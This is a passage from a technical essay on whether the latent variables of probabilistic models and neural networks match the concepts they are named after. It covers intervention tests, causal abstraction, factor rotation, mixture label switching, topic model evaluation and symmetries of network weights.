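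Size matters partly because the arrows of a small network contain a good deal of information. Suppose someone has the three names from the lawn network but no longer knows which node each belongs to. There are six ways to assign them. Wet grass must be the node with two incoming arrows, which leaves two possible assignments, and a month or two of rain records would probably be enough to tell which is right. The Asia network, the medical example from the previous section, has eight variables, so there are 40,320 ways to assign the names. Only one fits the arrows, provided the person knows which conditions cause which.

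However, the arrows don't show whether a network is about pavements or sleep, so the person also needs to know the subject. Even knowing the subject would not help with the digit classifier. Each of its 1,024 hidden neurons connects to every pixel and every output, so their connections don't distinguish one neuron from another, and nobody has a list of 1,024 concepts to assign to them.

One commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* pointed out that a neural network would also be easy to interpret if someone chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and designed the weights to fit. Deep learning instead learns the weights from data, so no one assigns the neurons meanings beforehand. By the same reasoning, a probabilistic model loses much of its advantage in interpretability when software learns its structure from data.

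Engineers give a variable its meaning by deciding how it connects to measurements. If the lawn's owner enters readings from a rain gauge under "rain", the gauge connects the variable to the weather, and renaming the variable G0034 would not break the connection. Latent variables connect to measurements only indirectly. In the trauma network that Kyrimi and colleagues tested, nobody measured whether enough oxygen was reaching the tissues. The variable for this gets its meaning from the tables that link it to blood pressure, lactate and other measurements, so how well it matches the concept depends on how accurate those tables are.

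Wentworth's third step also doesn't cover how a model reaches its answer, which people want an interpretation to show. If the lawn's variables had random names, a person could still see that G2 makes G1 less likely once G3 is known, and could check the fall from 46% to 24% by hand. Another commenter imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some large causal network inside it. That would be a major advance even if nobody knew what the nodes represented, and people who build a Bayesian network already know this about their model. The person who replied partly accepted the point, but added that a Bayesian network and a neural network, considered without the inference procedure, are both just circuits.

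### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution.

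The lawn network with random names is still simulatable but no longer decomposable. Quick Medical Reference is decomposable because its variables are familiar diseases and symptoms, but it has thousands of them, so it isn't simulatable. The digit classifier has neither property. It performs 813,056 multiplications per image, which would take a person more than nine days at one per second. Lipton warns against judging by the type of model, because a compact neural network can be easier to work through than a very large linear model or a deep decision tree.

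Decomposability comes closest to a match but is a weaker requirement, because each part needs only an intuitive explanation, which can be false. Every part of the mislabelled lawn network has an intuitive explanation, so the network is decomposable even though its labels are wrong.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a formal definition. Let the function $m$ be the model, let $h$ be the user's own reasoning, and let $\tau$ translate the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

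$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$. Translating the model's answer then gives the same result as translating the input and reasoning it out oneself. In their example, the inputs are pictures of the digits zero and one in various colours. A user who learns that a picture is neither a one nor red concludes that the digit is even, and the model's output should translate to "even" as well.

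Under this definition, interpretability is a matter of degree, because the equation may hold for some inputs and not others. Checking the equation also takes a lot of work, because even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, or about $10^{30}$. If the answer depends on the picture only through ten yes-or-no concepts, the step from concepts to answer has just 1,024 cases. This is a good reason to build models around named concepts, although someone still has to check that the model assigns the right concepts to each picture.

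But the equation compares the model with a user, and both can be wrong. A gardener may not know about the sensor that keeps the sprinkler off when it rains. That gardener will agree with everything the lawn network concludes, so the network will count as fully interpretable to them.

Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a requirement that comes closer to demanding a match. A translation is sound only if the original term and its translation apply to the same objects. "Red" may become the Latin "rubrum", but not "unum", which means "one". Labels can still mislead when the translation is sound. In one of their examples, the model's component named "unum" is active for zeros and the one named "nulla" for ones. With the right translation, the equation holds and the model correctly classes zero as even, but a reader who trusted the Latin names would mistake zeros for ones and ones for zeros.

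### Four tests of a match

The most direct test is to compare the component with an independent measurement, one that wasn't used to calculate its value. Given 100 wet mornings, the correctly labelled lawn network predicts overnight rain before about 46 of them, and the mislabelled one predicts it before 62. Chance would typically shift the count by about five, so checking a rain gauge on 100 wet mornings should be enough to tell the networks apart.

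Many latent variables have no direct measurement like a rain gauge, and any test that stands in for one may itself have a wishful name. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint about such names to the tests used to evaluate AI. By 2021, machines had exceeded human scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation without coming close to general language understanding. So a variable called "intelligence" may agree with a test called "intelligence" even if neither measures intelligence.

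Another test is to intervene, which means changing something deliberately instead of waiting for it to vary. If the owner waters the lawn with a hose and enters this in the network as an intervention, the probability of rain should stay at 20%, because wetting the grass doesn't affect last night's weather. If the component labelled "rain" jumps to 46%, it is tracking wet grass. A user can also change the component and compare the network's predictions with what happens in the world. When "rain" is set to true, the correct network predicts wet grass with a probability of 92.7%, which matches what happens after real rain, while the mislabelled network predicts 83.8%.

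Interventions can expose failures that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Lipton describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The output matched "risk of death under the usual treatment", but a hospital deciding whom to treat first needs the risk without that treatment. If it used this model, it would take away the care that had kept the asthma patients alive.

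Researchers can also refit the model from a different random starting point or on a different sample of data, then check whether the same component still tracks the same concept. If it doesn't, the original match was specific to one training run. The next section explains when data can determine a latent variable's meaning.

It helps to vary the rest of the model too. Lipton's example is the weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 2% and 4%. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but overall, 9.1% of vaccinated people catch flu and only 6.9% of unvaccinated people do, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, and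 adding age would make it negative. The label is accurate in both models, but it would be wrong to read the weight as the effect of the vaccine in the model without age.

The last test uses unusual cases in which the concept occurs without the things that normally accompany it, or they occur without the concept. Rain on a lawn under a tarpaulin leaves the grass dry, and heavy dew wets it without rain. Wentworth uses the word "robustly" in describing a tree neuron, and cases like these show what that word requires. A neuron that responds to trees in daylight photographs may be responding to green texture, and testing it on pictures of bare trees and green carpets would show whether it is.

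Failing a test is more informative than passing one. For example, a variable that tracks cloud cover instead of rain is stable across refits and would agree quite well with a rain gauge. Only an intervention or a run of dry, cloudy nights would show that it doesn't track rain.

### Why the translation has to be simple

The definition of a match requires a simple translation because, without that restriction, almost anything matches anything. For example, a person with a table that lists every date last year and whether it rained can translate those dates into rain or no rain without error. The information about the weather comes entirely from the table, which can't be used to predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

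*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem affects causal abstraction, a leading method for interpreting neural networks. Causal abstraction is a strict form of the intervention test. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for a map between those variables and the network's activations. If changing the activations has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

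One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. To test the proposal, researchers run the network on this sentence and on another where the first person is the giver. They then take the part of the second run's activations that supposedly stores this variable and copy it into the first run. If the proposal is right, the network should now answer Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

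The relevant information may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first re-express a layer's activations $h$ as an equally long list of new numbers $\phi(h)$. They swap some of those numbers and then convert the list back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big).$$

The map $\phi$ is the translation. In the simplest case, it leaves the neurons unchanged. A linear map takes weighted sums of them, and a non-linear map can itself be a neural network.

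Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a suitable map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Every layer must also have some activations that lead to each possible output, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Each set of activations then uniquely identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up the value of any variable the algorithm requires and select activations that produce the right answer.

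Such maps can be learned in practice. In experiments on Pythia, a family of small language models, they reached perfect accuracy on the task with the names even for untrained models with random weights. They also worked, though less well, for fully trained models too small to do the task. For the largest model tested, which has 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model itself began to master the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

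One way to detect the trick is to test the map on sentences with names that did not appear while it was being fitted. In one such test, accuracy collapsed, just as the table of dates fails for tomorrow. A claimed match should therefore hold on new cases, under a kind of map chosen beforehand, and it should disappear when the same procedure is applied to a network with random weights. These precautions help, but they don't determine how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide this and recommend judging case by case. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves.

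This makes labels more useful than Wentworth allows. A person who names a variable "rain" before seeing the data has committed to a very simple translation, which rain gauge readings can disprove. Someone who searches a trained network for whatever tracks rain has far more freedom in choosing a translation, so they can more easily find a spurious match.

### Programs written by a language model

People who write probabilistic programs usually choose the names used in them. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a researcher in probabilistic programming was optimistic about software that writes such programs automatically, because people design the building blocks it can use. The researcher cited the Unity game engine and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as models that may be too complex for any one person to grasp but are still far easier to interpret than a trained neural network. Byrnes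 doubted that the same would hold for a model of the whole world, partly because nobody knew how to label all its parts in English automatically.

Language models can now supply the names, which makes McDermott's warning more relevant. Suppose a clinic asks one for a program that predicts missed appointments from attendance records. It writes a program with a latent variable `motivation`, $z$, which has a standard normal prior for each patient and affects two things:

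$$P(\text{missed}) = s(a - bz), \qquad P(\text{late}) = s(c - dz).$$

Here $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $b$ and $d$ are positive. The program is short, and anyone who can code can follow it. It could then report to the staff that a patient will probably miss the next appointment because of low motivation.

With `motivation` renamed to G0034, the variable is just something that makes a patient both punctual and likely to attend. Living near the clinic would do that. The program would make exactly the same predictions if it used $-z$ instead and called it `travel_difficulty`, so no attendance record could be evidence for one name over the other.

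The four tests could distinguish motivation from ease of travel. The clinic could compare $z$ with a questionnaire about motivation and with each patient's travel time, and offer free taxis to a random half of the patients. If those patients' inferred `motivation` rises as soon as the taxis start, the variable is tracking travel. Telephone appointments are unusual cases that would also help, because patients still need motivation to attend but don't have to travel.

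Here, refitting can include asking the language model to write the program again, as well as estimating its numbers again. If the equations stay the same but the variable's name changes to `reliability` or `health_anxiety`, the name depends mostly on what the language model learned in training about plausible explanations, and little on the clinic's data. That training included a lot of text about why people miss appointments, so the name is still a useful hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

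### Latent variables that are sentences

In the examples so far, the software ignored the variables' names. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system in which names affect the calculations. The system, called "Scientist AI", is meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories made of statements in ordinary or formal language, and its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability that a statement is true. A latent variable in this system is a statement whose truth nobody has observed.

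Replacing the statements with Wentworth's random strings would ruin such a system, because the neural network reads the words of each statement. The label is therefore part of the model, but that doesn't show that the variable matches the concept it names. The variable "this drug prevents strokes" might track whether the drug prevents strokes or whether people usually write that it does.

The proposal tries to keep these apart by treating "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as different variables. A document that contains X is conclusive evidence that someone wrote X, but the truth of X is only one possible cause of the document, along with others such as the author's intentions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the proposal, requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone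 asserts X. It reserves direct statements of fact for measurements, proofs, computed results and hypotheses, and records nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made.

They also accept McDermott's point, in effect, when they write that a statement's meaning must be anchored by evidence, "not by surface wording alone". The step that converts raw text into statements would have to do this, but they specify only what it must achieve and give no finished algorithm. They also assume that facts will usually explain the data more compactly than other hypotheses, because one fact can account for many people's claims, and that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They describe both assumptions as premises that experiments still have to confirm.

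To test whether a variable matches the concept of truth, researchers could withhold the measurements that overturned a popular belief and see whether the model gives the belief a lower probability of being true than its popularity alone would suggest. They could add thousands of copies of the same unsupported claim to the data, which should make "someone wrote X" more probable but barely change the probability of "X is true". They could also reword a statement or translate it into French, which should not change its probability.

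Part of the training encourages something else, namely consistency. The system can estimate the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ directly, or by averaging over a latent statement $z$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z, x).$$

On the lawn, the probability of wet grass should equal $0.2 \times 0.927 + 0.8 \times 0.275$, or 40.5%, whichever way the system calculates it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models, which have no such training, satisfy this equation when they have to infer the latent variable from context. Earlier studies it cites found that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The test is useful because inconsistent probabilities cannot all be correct. But passing it does not show that a variable matches its name, since the lawn network with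 its two names swapped is still consistent and is wrong about the rain.

Even if every statement matched what its words describe, people could not always follow how the system reached a probability. Estimating the probability of rain from wet grass means summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else the question leaves out, and the inference machine learns to approximate that sum. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable, much like a physicist's intuition about flowing water. Users could ask for an explanation made up of further statements, each with its own probability. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, which such an explanation would leave out.

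## Learned latent variables that have no fixed meaning

The person who builds the lawn network decides what each variable will stand for before looking at any data. But analysts often choose how many latent variables a model will have, let software estimate the rest, and name the variables afterwards. Even in many models far simpler than a neural network, latent variables learned this way have no fixed meaning.

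### What data can determine

A model with parameters $\theta$ implies a distribution $p_\theta(x)$ for the data. The parameters are identifiable if different values always imply different distributions:

$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. A coin's bias is identifiable because coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.3 come up heads at different rates in the long run. The lawn network is not identifiable from a record of wet and dry mornings alone. That record determines only the share of mornings that are wet, 40.5%, and infinitely many settings of the network's six probabilities produce that share.

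Many models fall in between. Data determine their parameters except for a symmetry, a change to the parameters or latent variables that leaves the distribution of the data the same. If $G$ is the set of a model's symmetries, the condition becomes

$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta' = g(\theta)\ \text{ for some } g \in G.$$

Enough data will reveal the distribution they come from. They will reveal the latent variables behind that distribution only up to the model's symmetries, and only if the model's assumptions are right. The data can't reveal what those variables stand for, because $p(x)$ has no term for the concept a person has in mind.

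### Two groups with interchangeable names

Suppose bird ringers measure the wings of many sparrowhawks but don't record their sex. Female sparrowhawks are much larger than males. Say that 60% of the birds are males with an average wing of 200 mm, the rest are females with an average of 240 mm, and both sexes have a standard deviation of 5 mm. A mixture model describes the measurements as coming from two groups:

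$$p(x) = 0.6\,N(x;\,200,\,5^2) + 0.4\,N(x;\,240,\,5^2).$$

The two terms can be swapped without changing the probability of any measurement, so it doesn't matter whether the males are group 1 and the females group 2 or the reverse. If the prior is also unchanged by the swap, the posterior has two equally high peaks, one for each way of numbering the groups. A model with ten groups has 3,628,800 such peaks. The hidden neurons of a network can be swapped in the same way.

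Averaging each group's parameters over posterior samples therefore gives meaningless results, as *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) points out. A sampler that explores the whole posterior spends half its time at each peak, switching the labels as it goes. The average for each group is then 220 mm, with half the birds in each, yet only about one bird in 740 has a wing within 5 mm of that length. The posterior probability that a given bird belongs to group 1 is no more useful, because it is always one half, even for a bird with a 241 mm wing. With $k$ groups it is always $1/k$, according to *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025).

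In practice, a sampler may stay at one peak and produce sensible averages, but only because it has missed half of the posterior. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) gives a quick check based on this. If the output favours one numbering, the sampler has not converged properly.

The simplest remedy is to ask only questions whose answers don't depend on how the groups are numbered. For example, the model can estimate the probability that two particular birds belong to the same group, or the share of birds in the group with the longer wings.

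Another remedy is to require group 1 to have the smaller mean. This works well for the hawks, but it can distort the results when the groups are hard to tell apart. Suppose there is really only one group, and the two means have independent normal posteriors, each centred on 220 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the smaller value in every sample goes to group 1, the averages come out at about 219.4 and 220.6 mm, so the ordering rule creates a gap of just over 1 mm.

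The rule makes the label mean "shorter wings", not "male". In most songbirds the males have slightly longer wings, so an analyst used to songbirds might call group 1 "female" and be wrong about nearly every hawk. To correct the mistake, someone has to find out the sex of a few birds, because more wing measurements would not help.

### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis explains why many measurements are correlated by assuming that they depend on a few continuous latent variables, called factors. Psychologists have used it since the early twentieth century to study intelligence and personality. The model is

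$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ holds a person's test scores, $\eta$ holds the factors and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each test. The loading matrix $\Lambda$ specifies how strongly each test depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, the predicted covariance of the scores is $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ contains the variances of the noise.

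Suppose there are three verbal and three numerical tests, all with a variance of one. An analyst finds two factors and calls them verbal and numerical ability. Each verbal test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on them, and each numerical test has 0.2 and 0.8. A colleague multiplies the loadings by a matrix that rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

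| | Verbal ability | Numerical ability | General ability | Leaning towards numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Each numerical test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

In the colleague's analysis, shown in the last two columns, all six tests depend equally on one factor, which suggests general ability, while the other factor separates people who are better with numbers from people who are better with words. But both analyses predict the same correlations. For two verbal tests, the original loadings give $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, and the rotated ones give $0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68$. For a verbal and a numerical test, the figures are $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$ and $0.50 - 0.18 = 0.32$.

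The same is true of every angle, because a rotation matrix multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix. The algebra takes one line, as in *Multi-study Factor Analysis* (2016):

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{\top} = \Lambda R R^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}.$$

If the factors are normally distributed, no other statistic can help either, because rotating uncorrelated normal variables with equal variances doesn't change the shape of their joint distribution. A later section explains what this means for the latent variables of a VAE, which have the same prior.

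Rotation changes people's scores as well as the names of the factors. Someone with a verbal score of 2 and a numerical score of 0 has a general ability of 1.41 and a leaning of −1.41 in the other analysis. One report would describe this person as average with numbers, and the other as well above average in general ability. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) notes that rotation doesn't matter for predicting data but does matter for interpreting the factors. Accurate predictions therefore don't determine which explanation to give.

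### How analysts choose a rotation

One common solution is to fix some loadings at zero. With $K$ factors, this takes at least $K(K-1)/2$ zeros in suitable places, and *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) shows which patterns are enough. Two factors need only one zero, usually placed in the first row so that the first test depends on only one factor.

In the example, if a vocabulary test is listed first, it and the other verbal tests get loadings of 0.82 and 0, while the numerical tests get 0.39 and 0.73. The result looks like a broad, mainly verbal ability plus a special talent for numbers. If an arithmetic test is listed first, the result looks like a broad, mainly numerical ability plus a special talent for words. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the interpretation depends on the order of the tests.

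The convention also requires the second test to depend on the second factor. This requirement fails if the first two tests are both verbal, because they have the same loadings. *When it counts* (2023) describes a more flexible pattern of zeros without this restriction.

Analysts also have to choose a unit for each factor, since doubling a factor's scores and halving its loadings leaves the model's predictions unchanged. They usually set either the factor's variance or one of its loadings to one. The sign is arbitrary too, so a factor called extraversion in one analysis may come out as introversion in the next.

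Others look for the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed rules for what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on only some of the factors. In the extreme case, which *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) calls perfect simple structure, each test depends on at most one. Varimax, a popular method, maximises the variance of the squared loadings, which favours columns that mix large and small loadings. For the six tests, that variance is 0.09 when the factors are verbal and numerical ability, and zero when they are general ability and a leaning, so varimax produces the first pair.

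If the factors are allowed to correlate, an even simpler solution also reproduces all the correlations between the tests. Each test has a loading of 0.82 on its own ability and zero on the other, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.47.

These rules are useful, but each one is an assumption about how abilities work. If a general ability affects every test, varimax will tend to hide it by spreading it over several factors. Priors that favour loadings near zero also single out a rotation, but that preference also comes from the analyst. Data can contradict such an assumption only when the assumption does more than choose a rotation. For example, a model in which each test depends on one of several uncorrelated factors predicts zero correlation between verbal and numerical tests, but the observed correlation is 0.32.

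### When a factor is mistaken for a thing

After choosing a rotation, the analyst names each factor based on the tests that have high loadings on it. Having a name can lead people to reify the factor, or treat it as a real thing. This is much like McDermott's wishful mnemonics. Cliff (1983), in *Some Cautions Concerning the Application of Causal Modeling Methods*, warned psychologists that taking models fitted to correlations literally can lead to questionable conclusions.

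Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model can fit well even if its latent variable doesn't exist. In one of their examples, people toss several coins, and a researcher treats each toss as an answer to a test question. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Someone who tossed eight heads out of ten would get a high ability score, even though no such ability exists. A second round of tosses would reveal the mistake, because the high scorers would average five heads like everyone else.

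Good fit doesn't show what form a latent variable takes either. A model with several continuous factors predicts the same means and covariances as one that sorts people into types, provided there is one more type than there are factors. So covariances alone can't distinguish the Big Five personality factors from six types of people. Among the sparrowhawks, females have longer wings and legs, so wing and leg length are correlated across the whole sample. A continuous factor called "size" would account for that correlation just as well as two sexes. A histogram of wing lengths would show two separate clumps, which an analyst looking only at covariances would miss.

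Borsboom and his co-authors argue that the usual latent variable models make sense only if the variables are real, since calling a score an estimate implies that there is a true value it could differ from. Peterson disagrees, arguing in *Methodological empiricism* that social scientists can justify these models without assuming that the variables exist.

Their argument about individuals matters more for explaining predictions. Factor models of intelligence describe differences between people, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that such models can't show what happens inside any one person. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence. They also describe simulations in which the number of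 factors varied from person to person, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the group extremely well.

The explanation "she solved it because she is highly intelligent" places her among people who usually solve such problems, but it doesn't describe how she solved this one. "The grass is wet because it rained" is a different kind of explanation, because the rain wet that particular lawn on that particular night.

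According to VanderWeele's *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, analysts nonetheless often treat a factor as a single variable with causal effects of its own, which the statistics don't establish. Slides by VanderWeele (2024) cite a statistical test that can reject this reading. Suppose a "wellbeing" factor has twice the loading on a question about energy as on one about sleep. A treatment that works only through wellbeing should then change the answers about energy twice as much. If the treatment improves sleep but leaves energy the same, it can't be working only through wellbeing. Passing the test would not prove that the factor is real.

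### Can people recognise a learned topic?

The most direct evidence on whether people can make sense of learned latent variables comes from topic models, which find themes in large collections of text. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. The software numbers the topics in no particular order, so topic 7 in one run may be topic 31 in the next. People name each topic by reading its most probable words. Dieng described latent variables as carrying meaning and gives the themes of a document collection as an example.

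Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether topics made sense to readers. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an "intruder" word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to find it. Most people quickly spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic has no recognisable theme, people have to guess, and are right about one time in six.

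The researchers compared LDA with an older model, pLSI, and with the correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They fitted each with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers completed each task. The researchers also measured held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words of documents not used to fit it.

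The correlated model generally predicted best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each unseen word a probability about 4% higher than LDA did, on average. But its topics did worst in the intruder test, where LDA usually came first. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have less recognisable topics. One LDA topic contained the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

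In another task, people saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and had to find the topic that the model had not assigned to the document. The correlated model did worst again.

This is good evidence that a model can predict well without having recognisable topics, but it doesn't show that better prediction makes topics less recognisable. The study included only 18 fitted models, and the test may have been harder with the correlated model because, as Chang and colleagues point out, its intruders could come from closely related topics.

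### Replacing readers with a formula

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula to replace them. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), scores a pair of words by how often they occur close together:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}.$$

If two words each occur in 1% of ten-word passages and occur together in 0.5%, their score is 0.74. The score is zero for unrelated words and one for words that always appear together. A topic's coherence is usually the average score over pairs of its top words.

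Early studies found that this score agreed reasonably well with human judgments. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers that claimed that neural networks produced more coherent topics, and found that none had systematically asked people to judge the topics. They compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic because they calculated that eight were too few to detect differences reliably.

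NPMI gave clearly higher scores to one of the neural models, a type of VAE. People's judgments were mixed, with the VAE doing better in the intruder test but LDA getting better ratings for how well the words went together. Even with the most reliable formula tested, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in people's judgments. The formulas gave higher scores to obscure topics. People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA but only about 70% for the VAE.

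The intruder test can miss topics that match a real concept. One LDA topic contained bedroom, bath, taxes, broker and weeks, and only 23% of people found the intruder. But these words are typical of property listings in the *New York Times*, so the topic tracked a real kind of document, even though its top words didn't make that obvious.

The same problem occurs with specialist texts. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and gave the intruder test to philosophy students. Top2Vec had the highest coherence but the lowest accuracy, at 69%, while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%. Some intruders were easier to spot, but correcting for this didn't change the ranking. The confidence intervals were wide, so the order of the models is less certain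 than the mismatch between coherence and the students' accuracy.

A separate group of philosophy students judged whether sets of eight words came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best on this task. Its topics were easy to tell apart, even though the words within each were harder to recognise as a group.

All these tests mainly use lists of words, but a topic also has to track what documents are about. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to read a topic's keywords and seven of its documents, name the category, and judge how well other documents fitted that name. A good topic should make up a large share of each document that people think fits. This is much closer to testing whether a topic matches a concept, because it compares the latent variable's value with an independent judgment of the concept.

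People often chose similar names for a topic. One topic, from summaries of American bills, had the words fuel, credit, revenue, internal and property, and three people named it "Renewable energy tax and biofuel", "Energy tax credits, Alternative fuel credits" and "Energy Tax Policy". LDA's topic shares agreed with people's judgments at least as well as those of two newer models did. NPMI had almost no correlation with these results (between −0.18 and 0.01).

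The best language models could replace a single annotator, which would make the test much cheaper. However, a model that replaces only one person can't show disagreement among annotators, which is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic.

BERTopic, which had the most recognisable word lists in the philosophy study, did worst here. For several of its topics, documents with higher scores tended to fit people's categories less well. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a recognisable word list is not enough to show that a topic's meaning matches its name.

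## Why probability distributions on network weights do not explain them

In a Bayesian neural network, every weight has a posterior distribution, just as the coin's bias did. Software can print the same summary for both, for example a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The coin's mean estimates how often heads will come up, and its standard deviation measures how uncertain that estimate is. The same numbers for the weight between the 400th pixel and the 17th hidden neuron don't describe anything a person would recognise.

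Baudart and colleagues make this point in one sentence, that a deep network's parameters are just as opaque with probabilistic programming as without it. They don't argue for it, but an argument can be built from four premises:

1. A parameter's value helps to explain a prediction only if it has a fixed meaning, so that the same number stands for the same thing each time someone fits the model.
2. Data determine a network's weights only up to symmetries, and these symmetries change what an individual weight does.
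3. The usual prior, which is the same normal distribution for every weight, contains no concept from the subject the network is about.
4. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the data. It makes some values of a weight more probable than others, but it can't supply a meaning that neither of them contains.

The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because a weight does have a definite role within one trained network, and a patient person could trace what it contributes to an output. The argument therefore shows only that a distribution over the weights doesn't help us understand the network, which is enough to support the claim of "just as opaque." It doesn't show that trained networks are impossible to understand, and a later section describes what researchers have learned by studying individual neurons.

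### Eight versions of one network

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to check completely:

$$f(x) = v_1\tanh(w_1x) + v_2\tanh(w_2x).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The incoming weight $w$ sets how steeply a neuron responds to the input, and the outgoing weight $v$ sets how much that response counts in the output. Suppose $x$ is the dose of a drug and $f(x)$ is the resulting change in blood pressure, both in convenient units. With the weights $(w_1, v_1, w_2, v_2) = (2, 1, 0.5, -3)$, a dose of one gives

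$$f(1) = \tanh(2) - 3\tanh(0.5) = 0.964 - 1.386 = -0.42,$$

so blood pressure falls by 0.42 units.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, only changes the order in which the formula adds its two terms. This is a permutation symmetry. There is also a sign symmetry. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of both weights of a neuron leaves its contribution the same. Two possible orders and two possible signs for each neuron give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ versions:

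| Version | $w_1$ | $v_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

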